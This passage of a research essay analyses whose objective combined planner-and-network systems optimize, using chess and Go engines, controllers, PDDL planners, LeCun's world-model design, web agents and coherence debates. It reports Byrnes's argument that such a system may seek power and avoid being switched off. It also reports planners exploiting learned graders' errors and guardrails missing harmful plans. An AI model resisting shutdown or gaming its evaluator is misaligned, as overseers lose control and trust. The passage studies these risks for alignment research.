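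Choosing the best of 25 heuristics is also safer than choosing the plan with the highest learned score. The researchers chose each heuristic by how many training problems the planner solved with it, so a candidate couldn't win just because another network scored it highly. It could still win partly by luck or because it suited the smaller training problems. In that case, the search might be slower or the plan longer on the test problems, but any plan the planner found would still reach the goal in the file.

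## Whose objective the combined system optimizes

The planner that left the courier company's van at the clinic met the goal in its file but didn't do what the company wanted. A similar mismatch can occur within a single system when its rules and its networks favour different outcomes. To say whose objective such a system optimizes, we need to know whether its choices depend on the rules or the networks.

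### Six candidates

People can mean at least six things by a system's objective:

- the intention of the designer or user
- the written rule or cost, an explicit formula that scores outcomes
- the training reward, which shaped the networks
- the evaluator's output, meaning whatever the network scores highly now
- the prior policy's habits, meaning what the network would do without planning
- the goal as translated from a request by a language model.

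| Candidate | Game engine | Predictive controller | Language model with classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Choice of game and of what counts as success | Choice of task | The purpose behind the request |
| Written rule or cost | Scores of finished games | Reward or cost of each step, or a learned copy of it | Goal line and any cost to minimize |
| Training reward | Game results | Rewards observed in training | Whatever trained the language model |
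| Evaluator's output | Scores of unfinished positions | Terminal value | Heuristic, if a model wrote one |
| Habits | Moves the prior policy favours before any search | Action sequences the policy network proposes | What the model usually writes for such requests |
| Goal as translated | None | None, unless a model sets the goal | The same goal line |

A learned evaluator can have habits that serve no objective. During self-play, the Go program KataGo forces some extra visits to moves picked by random noise, in case one of them is good. Most are bad, and a network trained on the raw visit counts would learn to give them more probability anyway. KataGo therefore subtracts the extra visits from the training targets (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Without this step, the trained network gave more probability to many bad moves near the edge of the board.

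### Changing one component at a time

When all the candidate objectives favour the same action, we can't tell from the system's behaviour which one it optimizes. We can test this by replacing one component with another that ranks outcomes differently, keeping everything else fixed, and looking at what the system does. The system's choices follow that component if its new choice ranks higher than its old one under the replacement's ranking. This condition matters because changing a component that doesn't rank outcomes can also affect choices. For example, closing a road on the map would change the van's route.

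If a designer changes the rules of a game, the engine's networks will still reflect the old rules until the engine is retrained. The tests below change the rules after training, without retraining the networks, because this shows what the finished system depends on when it acts.

Suppose that a trained program like AlphaZero has to play a version of chess in which stalemate is a win for the side that delivers it. We update the rules that score finished games but leave the network alone. White can play X, which gives stalemate immediately, or Y, which keeps an advantage that the network scores at 0.6. Under the ordinary rules, X is worth 0 and Y is the right move. Under the new rules, X is worth 1, but the search only discovers this when it visits X. Its prior will be low, because giving stalemate from a good position was a mistake in the training games. With no other moves available and an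 exploration constant of 1, the PUCT rule gives:

| Prior for X | First visit to X | X has the most visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Simulation 54 | Simulation 107 |
| 1% | About simulation 3,800 | About simulation 7,600 |

With a prior of 1% and 800 simulations, the program plays Y as if the rules had not changed, even though the winning result is one move away. An engine that examined every legal move would find X immediately. If the stalemate were 40 moves away, neither program's search would be likely to reach it, and the old evaluations would decide the move.

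The goal line in a PDDL file controls the plan much more directly. In the delivery problem, deleting the condition that the records must reach the clinic shortens the plan from six actions to four. Once the file exists, changing the original request has no effect on the plan.

Replacing the planner's heuristic doesn't change the goal either. Suppose the records must now end up at the depot, but the planner keeps a heuristic that favours states with both parcels at the clinic. It might find a wasteful plan that takes the records to the clinic and brings them back, but any plan it returns will end with the records at the depot.

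### A new cost with an old terminal value

A predictive controller falls between these two cases. In the machine-part example, the part is at position x and the target is at 0. The cost of each step is x² plus the squared movement, and the exact terminal cost is 1.618x². Suppose an engineer moves the target to 1 and updates the step cost to match, but keeps the old terminal cost. The controller still has a perfect model of how the part moves. The table shows where the part comes to rest.

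| Window | Final position |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0.62 |
| 3 steps | 0.85 |
| 4 steps | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 0.98 |

With a one-step window, the new target has no influence. The controller's next move can't change the part's current error, so the choice depends only on the cost of moving and the old terminal value. With a two-step window, the part stops at 0.62, which no component specifies as a target. Each step added to the window closes about 62% of the remaining gap to the new target.

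A larger penalty on movement would give the old value more influence. If the penalty were 20 times as large, and the terminal value were exact for that penalty and the old target, the part would stop at 0.36 with a three-step window.

The general reason is that the written rewards determine how plans compare within the window, and the terminal value determines how they compare after it. If two plans earn the same reward inside the window, their ranking depends only on the terminal value.

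Reiter and colleagues mention earlier work that treats AlphaZero as a predictive controller, which makes the comparison with chess fairly direct. Chess gives no reward until the game ends, so unless the search reaches a final position, the written rules provide no basis for preferring one move to another, and the choice depends on the network's values and prior. A classical planner doesn't have this problem, because every plan it returns reaches the goal.

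The Bellman residual measures how well an evaluator fits the written objective. Under the old cost, the terminal value 1.618x² has a residual of zero everywhere. Under the new cost, the residual (the backed-up value minus the old one) is 1 − 2x, because the cost changed and the evaluator didn't. If the residual were still zero, it wouldn't matter where the planning window ended, because the evaluator would rank the later states as the written cost does.

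### Winning or winning by more

Sometimes the written objective is what the designer chose, but people want something else. In Go, the player with more points wins, and most programs that learn from self-play are trained only to win. A win by half a point and a win by 50 points both count as +1. Once such a program is almost certain to win, its objective barely penalizes a move that gives away ten points. This is fine for winning games, but less useful to a human player who wants to know which move was worth more points.

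Wu added a score term to KataGo to make it more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one player starts with extra stones. If m is the final margin in points, negative for a loss, the program's utility is

$$u(m)=\operatorname{sign}(m)+w\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{m-m_0}{b}\right)$$

where b is the width of the board and w is the weight on the score, which was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rises with the margin, most steeply near m₀, and flattens out far from it, so the program doesn't gain much from chasing huge but unlikely margins.

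For example, on a 19 × 19 board with w = 0.4 and m₀ = 10.5, a safe move might win by 10.5 points for certain, while a risky move usually wins by 29.5 but sometimes loses by 8.5. KataGo's utility is 1 for the safe win, 1.2 for the larger win and −1.2 for the loss, so it favours the risky move if that lowers the probability of winning by less than about 8.3 percentage points. A program that maximized only its probability of winning would always choose the safe move.

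The network also helps define the utility. At the start of each search, KataGo sets m₀ to the margin its network predicts for the current position. Suppose the risky move loses 5% of the time. With m₀ = 10.5, it is worth 1.08, so it beats the safe move. If the network wrongly predicted a win by 48.5 points, the safe move would be worth about 0.72 and the risky one 0.69. The preference would reverse even though the possible results and their probabilities were the same, because the error changes the objective itself, not only the estimates of how well each move satisfies it.

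The network's predictions don't by themselves show what the system optimizes. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, which Wu found made training more efficient, but a program could make the same predictions without using any of them to choose a move. If we set w to zero after training, the search would optimize only for winning, but the prior would probably still somewhat favor moves that gain points, because it had learned to imitate searches that included the score term.

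### LeCun's planner with a fixed cost and a trained critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposed putting a written objective at the centre of a much more general system. His proposed agent plans by model predictive control, using a learned world model to predict the results of its actions. The agent can also train a policy network to imitate the planner, which lets it act without searching.

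The cost of a state s has two parts:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs ICᵢ measure immediate "discomfort", such as physical damage, low battery power or the pain of a nearby human. Designers fix these functions in advance, and learning can't change them. LeCun argues that they must stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The critic terms TCⱼ are trained to predict future intrinsic costs, so they serve as a terminal value.

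More of the formula can change than this suggests. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the current task. If it could set the weight on a safety term to zero, that term would no longer affect planning, even though its function was unchanged. The intrinsic costs also depend on states that learned networks perceive or predict. If the meaning of those networks' internal representations changes, a fixed function of them may no longer measure the same thing. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published a few months before the paper, lists how to train the critic and the configurator among the open questions.

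The intervention test also applies to the critic. If engineers changed an intrinsic cost after training, the planner would use the new cost for the states it predicts, but the critic would still predict the old one. LeCun's design trains the critic on stored pairs of states and later costs, so engineers would also have to recalculate the stored costs. Otherwise, further training would keep fitting the critic to the old objective.

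### Byrnes's criticism

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that LeCun has not explained how to write intrinsic costs that would keep such a system under control. He begins with three of the proposed drives: hunger, pain and curiosity. A system that avoids low battery power, and predicts that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing these three drives would not be enough, because many useful goals, including designing a better solar cell, also give a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

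LeCun suggests adding social drives, such as a lower cost when nearby people are happy. Byrnes considers one way to build them. People would label video frames according to whether the humans in them seem happy or in pain, a network would learn to predict the labels, and engineers would then freeze it and use it as part of the intrinsic cost. This could go wrong in two ways:

- The frozen network may misjudge situations unlike those in its training data, so the written cost no longer matches the designers' intention.
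- The critic may misjudge future costs in unfamiliar situations, so the planner's choices no longer match the written cost.

The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans that score well and may find ones the networks misjudge. Byrnes imagines a system that learns to make films with strange textures because the textures happen to trigger its detector for human happiness. This overlaps with Turner's argument against searching for plans that a learned grader rates highly. Freezing the network prevents further training from changing it but doesn't correct its existing errors.

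The best-of-N sampling results support this part of the criticism, since selecting for a learned score made real systems' answers worse. They do not show that a planner would seek power or resist control. That conclusion also requires a system that can make long-range plans in the open world, and a cost that such plans would reduce. Byrnes's central claim is only that nobody has written down an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect safe behaviour from a highly capable system of this kind. He doesn't claim that writing one is impossible.

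### Later versions with guardrails

One reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address these problems. LeCun's later versions put more emphasis on separate safety terms. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) divides the cost into a task objective, which measures distance from the goal, and an immutable "guardrail objective". The planner minimizes both. LeCun (2024), also in slides, says that systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

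LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build systems around world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Slides by LeCun (2026) describe a planner that searches for actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails".

If "subject to" means a strict constraint, this is an important change from adding a penalty. With a penalty, a plan that completes the task perfectly but incurs a penalty of 5 for breaking a guardrail would beat a safe plan with a task cost of 6. A constraint would exclude the unsafe plan however well it performed.

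But a constraint works only if the system recognizes which plans violate it. Suppose that one candidate plan in 100 is harmful but scores better on the task than any safe plan, and that the guardrail misses one in 100 of these harmful plans. A planner that considers 100 plans will then choose a harmful one about 1% of the time. With 10,000 plans, it will do so about 63% of the time. The guardrail's error rate is the same in both cases, but a larger search is more likely to include a harmful plan that the guardrail misses.

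LeCun still treats the problem as one of engineering. In October 2026 he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). A fixed guardrail is reasonable when engineers can define and measure the danger, as they can with the force of a robot arm. Guardrails against deception or harm to people's interests are much harder to write, and Byrnes's objection is strongest in those cases.

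### One objective or a division of labour

Defining a system's objective as whatever its planner maximizes gives a precise answer for a classical planner, and correctly predicts that changing the specified goal will change the plan. For AlphaZero, the definition gives a mixture of estimated value and the network's prior move probabilities that depends on the search budget. Under this definition, replacing the network with a more accurate one would give the program a new objective, even if the engineers intended only to make it better at winning. Engineers also may not intend the maximized function to express the system's purpose, since they sometimes tune the function a controller optimizes away from the true objective to improve performance.

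We could instead define the objective as the one that best predicts behaviour. Someone who knows that AlphaZero plays to win can predict that it will beat them without knowing any of its moves in advance. They can also correctly predict that it will win more often when a better network replaces the old one. Their predictions are less reliable when the rules change. If stalemating the opponent became a win, they would expect the program to start doing it immediately, but whether it does depends on the prior and the number of simulations.

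The machine part shows the same weakness. After the target moves, a controller with a two-step window behaves as if its target were 0.62. That description is accurate until an engineer adds one step to the window, and the part then stops at 0.85. We can't use an objective fitted to past behaviour to predict what will happen after we replace a component unless we also know how the components work together.

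The remaining possibility is that the combined system has no single objective. On this view, the written rule governs the outcomes that the planner reaches, the evaluator governs the rest, and the prior influences what the planner examines. This predicts that a new stalemate rule will first affect moves that the search can check, that a new target will have more influence in a longer window, and that a new PDDL goal will take effect immediately. It also predicts that retraining can align the networks with the new rule, but only as far as the training data and method allow.

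This account is the best for predicting the effect of a replacement, but it requires access to the system's parts and describes ordinary behaviour less conveniently. It also doesn't imply that every combined system has conflicting objectives. If the evaluator has no Bellman residual under the written rewards, matches the rules at terminal states, and agrees with the prior about the best action, all three accounts predict the same choice.

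An engineer who changes a rule or reward should therefore measure the old evaluator's residual under the new rewards before combining it with the planner. A large residual suggests that the system may still optimize the old objective wherever the planner doesn't search far enough ahead. A small residual on familiar states doesn't rule this out, because the planner may search for plans that lead to unfamiliar ones.

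## What board games do and do not show about open-ended agents

A chess program can play to win because people have given it the rules in a form it can run. An agent that books travel or manages a company's accounts has no such rules, and often no agreed score either. Board games supply six things that open-ended tasks often lack, and each is needed for some form of consistency.

| What the game supplies | What depends on it |
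|---|---|
| Exact rules for simulating moves | A zero Bellman residual makes choices independent of search depth and replanning |
| A final score | Values that are consistent everywhere are also correct |
| A full view of the position | One position needs only one value |
| A complete list of legal moves | Enough search eventually tries the best move |
| Free retries in simulation | The planner can compare several options from the same starting point |
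| Unlimited self-play | Results keep correcting scores for the positions that play reaches |

### A learned model and the data behind it

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go while searching inside a learned model, so a planner can sometimes do without exact rules. But MuZero learns its model from sequences of moves it played. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with some simplifications, this training also reduces the model's error in valuing the program's own behaviour. Planning also requires the model to be right about behaviour the program hasn't tried.

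*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far the accuracy of MuZero's learned model extends, using 30 agents trained to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The errors were close to zero for very short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

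The researchers then tested how much planning the model could support. They replaced the value network's scores with random play inside the model, so the results depended more directly on the model. One version of the search used the policy prior, and the other gave every action the same prior.

| Task | Search with equal priors | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but far worse than with exact rules | Better than the prior alone |
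| Lunar Lander | Failed | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed | No better than the prior alone |

He and colleagues conclude that the prior keeps the search near actions that the model predicts well. In AlphaZero, the prior's influence fades as simulations increase, and an unlimited search would settle on the best move in the game. With a learned model, such a search would instead settle on the move the model rates best, and the weaker prior would let it explore sequences where the model is least accurate. Their experiments didn't include board games, and MuZero's search in Go kept improving with far more simulations than it used in training, so the effect need not be large in every task.

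A learned model can also make a program change its plan when nothing unexpected has happened. MuZero's model predicts an internal description of the position after a move, and once the move is played, MuZero computes another description from the real position. If the value network scores the two differently, the program may abandon its plan. With exact rules, the predicted position and the real one are the same, so the network gives them the same score.

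More data can correct the model, but only after the agent has acted. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were bad at valuing the better policies that the agents learned later, so planning with an early model would have struggled to find those policies. The agents reached them by acting, collecting new data and retraining. A new trial in a simulator uses only computation, but an agent that handles real orders may lose a customer. Even unlimited trials don't guarantee coverage, since KataGo learned too little about ring-shaped groups from self-play.

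### Hidden information and missing options

Web agents lack several of these supports at once. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form, a reward model scores them, and a tree search decides which to try. The agent can see the current page but not the data on the website's server.

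Two situations can look identical but have different values. Suppose an agent can reach the same checkout page in two ways. In one, it has already seen that the item is in stock, and the order will succeed 90% of the time. In the other, it has seen a warning that stock is low, and the order will succeed 10% of the time. An evaluator whose only input is the current page must give both cases the same score. If that score is 0.5, the Bellman residual is 0.4 in each case, and no single score can make both residuals zero.

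Giving the evaluator the whole history would solve this problem in principle. But long histories almost never repeat exactly, so the evaluator would rarely get two results for the same input. Its consistency would depend on how well it generalized between similar histories.

A web agent's list of options is also incomplete. The convergence proof for tree search assumes that the search keeps trying every legal move, but the agent can try only the actions its language model suggests. If the model includes a necessary action among its suggestions 90% of the time, independently at each of ten steps, the search has all ten actions available only 35% of the time. Searching the same suggestions for longer won't help in the other 65% of cases.

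Duplicate suggestions can distort the choice too. Suppose a model describes one action in three ways and an equally good alternative once. If the scoring errors for the four descriptions are independent and equally large, the search will choose the first action 75% of the time. Chess doesn't have this problem because a legal-move generator lists each move once. Dihan and colleagues reduce it by merging equivalent actions before the search chooses. They also remove actions that can't work, such as going back from the first page, and vary the information in the prompt to get more diverse suggestions.

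### Actions that cannot be undone

A chess program can examine a bad sacrifice in simulation and then play something else. But if a web agent explores by acting on the live site, trying an option may mean deleting a file or placing an order. Earlier web agents with tree search relied on being able to return to any previous page by starting again and repeating their actions. This fails if one of those actions changed the server's data.

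WebOperator sorts actions by whether they make lasting changes. Before a click, it treats most buttons as risky and links as safe. Afterwards, it checks which kind of request the browser sent, because some kinds normally only fetch data and others normally change it. If the action made a lasting change, the system discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page. These rules are sensible, but both checks would miss a logout link that sent an ordinary page request.

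To return to an earlier page safely, the agent repeats the necessary steps in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page doesn't match, the agent abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged. This restores some of the ability to retry that a game provides, but only for reversible actions.

When choosing among irreversible actions, an agent has to rely on the evaluator's score, with little help from search. When WebOperator's list of waiting actions becomes too long, it keeps only the highest-scoring irreversible action, since carrying out any of them would make the others obsolete. If the reward model has ranked two such actions wrongly, the agent can't discover the error by trying both.

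The system's rules can also reverse its preference between two actions when their scores and the page are unchanged, because the rules favour reversible actions early in the search and allow irreversible ones later. Delaying irreversible actions is reasonable, since they remove the chance to go back. An evaluator that included the value of that chance in its scores would also favour delay, without a rule that depends on the number of steps taken.

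Search can still be useful under these conditions. Dihan and colleagues report that WebOperator, using GPT-4o, succeeded on 54.6% of the 812 web tasks in the WebArena benchmark. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) reports 19.2% for an earlier tree-search agent using the same model, with results ranging from 11.3% on a copy of Reddit to 27.8% on a shopping site. WebOperator also generates better candidates, so the gap can't be attributed to its handling of irreversible actions alone. Because both systems used GPT-4o, the figures help compare search methods, but newer models have since overtaken it, so they are a poor guide to what web agents can do in 2026.

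### Who decides that a task is finished

Formal mathematics offers a search program most of what a board game does. A proof checker applies exact rules, the program has access to the whole proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. The number of possible steps is enormous, but the checker rejects invalid ones.

In a 2021 exchange with Ngo, a fellow alignment researcher, Yudkowsky thought that "a shallow mind" might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by combining patterns learned through self-play with very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. He didn't think that helping to solve AI alignment was a similar task. One difference is that a program can check a formal proof but not a proposed solution to alignment.

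Software tests fall in between, because they give exact results but a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in an untested case. When a language model judges an essay or a business plan, even the final score comes from a learned evaluator. The search can then make earlier steps consistent with that score, but nothing outside the networks shows whether the score is right.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how language models fail. They mostly used tasks with known answers or exact tests, and avoided language-model judges to keep their measurements well defined. For open-ended answers to safety questions, they could measure how much a model's answers varied but not how far the average answer was from a correct one.

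### Whether coherence leads to goals

Yudkowsky described many problems as searches for an input whose result scores highly. A chess engine fits this description almost literally, since it searches for moves that lead to a win under the rules. Ngo thought that AI systems could become much better than humans at understanding the world while remaining less "agentic", meaning less inclined to act in pursuit of goals. His example was a system that proves theorems far better than people do but has no goals about the outside world.

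Yudkowsky replied that someone who doesn't know what theorem proving has in common with other kinds of problem solving will overestimate how easily the two can be separated. He gave the analogy of training a system to drive red cars, which would also teach it most of what it needs to drive blue ones.

A strong game engine steers play towards victory against almost any opponent, but shows no tendency to steer anything else. This narrowness is weak evidence about general systems, because the engine's rules, moves and scores describe only the board. It cannot represent a plan that involves the world outside the game. An agent with a broad model of the world and many kinds of actions available wouldn't have this restriction.

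A related dispute concerns the theorems that link coherence to expected utility. Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence alone doesn't imply recognizable goals. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who notes that Ngo agrees with Shah, replied in 2021 that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. A system's actual preferences may still conflict with one another even if an observer can construct a utility function that fits its behaviour.

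In Grace's example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week, $1 more than for the basic membership, and can't attend the classes it upgraded for. If the assistant prefers better memberships and more money but weighs them differently each time, rather than wanting exactly this sequence of purchases, then it or its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects the corrected system to want much the same things as before and to pursue them with less waste, which would usually make it look more goal-directed.

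The strength of this pressure is unknown. According to AI Impacts, for it to change a system from within, the system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to matter. Game engines don't alter their own preferences, but training puts a similar pressure on them from outside. AlphaZero's inconsistency fell during training even without a penalty for it, presumably because inconsistent evaluations made it lose games. KataGo's misjudgement of rings rarely hurt its results in self-play, so there was little pressure in training to correct it. If nobody can reliably tell when an open-ended agent has made a wasteful choice, training will put less pressure on that choice too.

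*Agency and Coherence* quotes a similar argument by Yudkowsky about training. If training stops a system from trading five apples for two oranges and later trading the oranges for four apples, its separate decisions start to become consistent with one another, even without a mechanism that enforces consistency overall. The local checks behind Bellman consistency add up to broader consistency in the same way.

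The post adds that competing agents face more pressure to be coherent, because coherent agents can exploit incoherent ones. A commenter replied that coherence may take time. Suppose one agent is always coherent, and another takes an incoherent step 1% of the time but works 1% faster. The faster agent is more likely than not to complete a task of up to 68 steps without an incoherent one. It will therefore usually win at short tasks, so competition favours perfect coherence only when tasks are long or incoherent steps do serious harm.

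### Measuring the hot mess

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He recruited 14 researchers, some of whom listed 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed goal. Within each broad category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

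Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that this evidence reflects the opinions of a small group with similar backgrounds. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and they may have mistaken plans they couldn't understand for a lack of goals. He also notes that a system can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share it applies coherently falls by half, it is still five times as effective.

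Hägele and colleagues tested language models directly. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0%. Under squared error, a model that answers a four-option question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random scores 73%.

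The researchers tested the frontier models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, software problems and safety questions. The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Because harder questions require more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more inconsistent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* instead suggests that the inconsistency may come from the questions rather than the models, because a model that reasons for longer may be able to make a plausible case for more of the available answers.

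Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In another test, networks of different sizes learned to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably.

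These results don't show that better models pursue goals less consistently. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model can have a very high variance share yet rarely fail. In the earlier example, error-incoherence rises from 73% to 99% if the model picks a random wrong option only 1% of the time instead of 40%. The post also objects that the small networks in the imitation test were biased because they lacked ability, not because they pursued a wrong goal.

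One of the researchers replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. The researcher distinguished this from making few errors and from making related errors within a single attempt. A commenter pointed out that AI companies are trying to keep models coherent over longer tasks and treat this coherence as a measure of capability. The study used models from 2025, so the amounts of inconsistency may be out of date even if the relation with length still holds.

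Dividing error into bias and variance is useful for a planner because averaging reduces only the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If variance made up half of the error at first, it would make up about 3% of the remaining error after averaging 32 answers. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset its surroundings and try again. A chess program, however, can average over many simulated continuations before it makes a move.

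### Arguing from games in both directions

Game engines show that a system built on an inconsistent network can pursue one end strongly, contrary to what one might infer from the hot mess studies. Leela's evaluations are often inconsistent without search, but with search it plays at a superhuman level.

Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory that systems which optimize a fixed objective are an extremely small part of all possible dynamical systems. They therefore don't expect language models to become optimizers without considerable effort. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that the same is true of systems that can write grammatical sentences, yet training produces those. In a planner, the network doesn't have to become an optimizer, because the planning algorithm already searches for high scores and the network only has to supply useful scores.

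Search can turn an inconsistent network into a single-minded chess player, but this doesn't show that it can do the same for a language model with any task. A planner must be given a definition of success, a model that predicts the results of actions, and candidate actions to compare. Engineers can sometimes provide these by writing tests for a program or building a copy of a website where mistakes do no harm, and the evidence from games is more relevant to those tasks. Even then, search can favor actions that the evaluator overrates, and there may be no opponent to offset this upward bias.

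A language model can also supply the missing parts, but then the system's consistency depends on the model. Suppose an agent works on a project for 30 days and asks a language model to restate the goal each morning. If each restatement has an independent 5% chance of changing the goal significantly, there is a 79% chance of at least one change. A perfect planner would pursue each new version as efficiently as the last. Storing the original goal would prevent these changes but, as with planning files, would also preserve any mistake in it.
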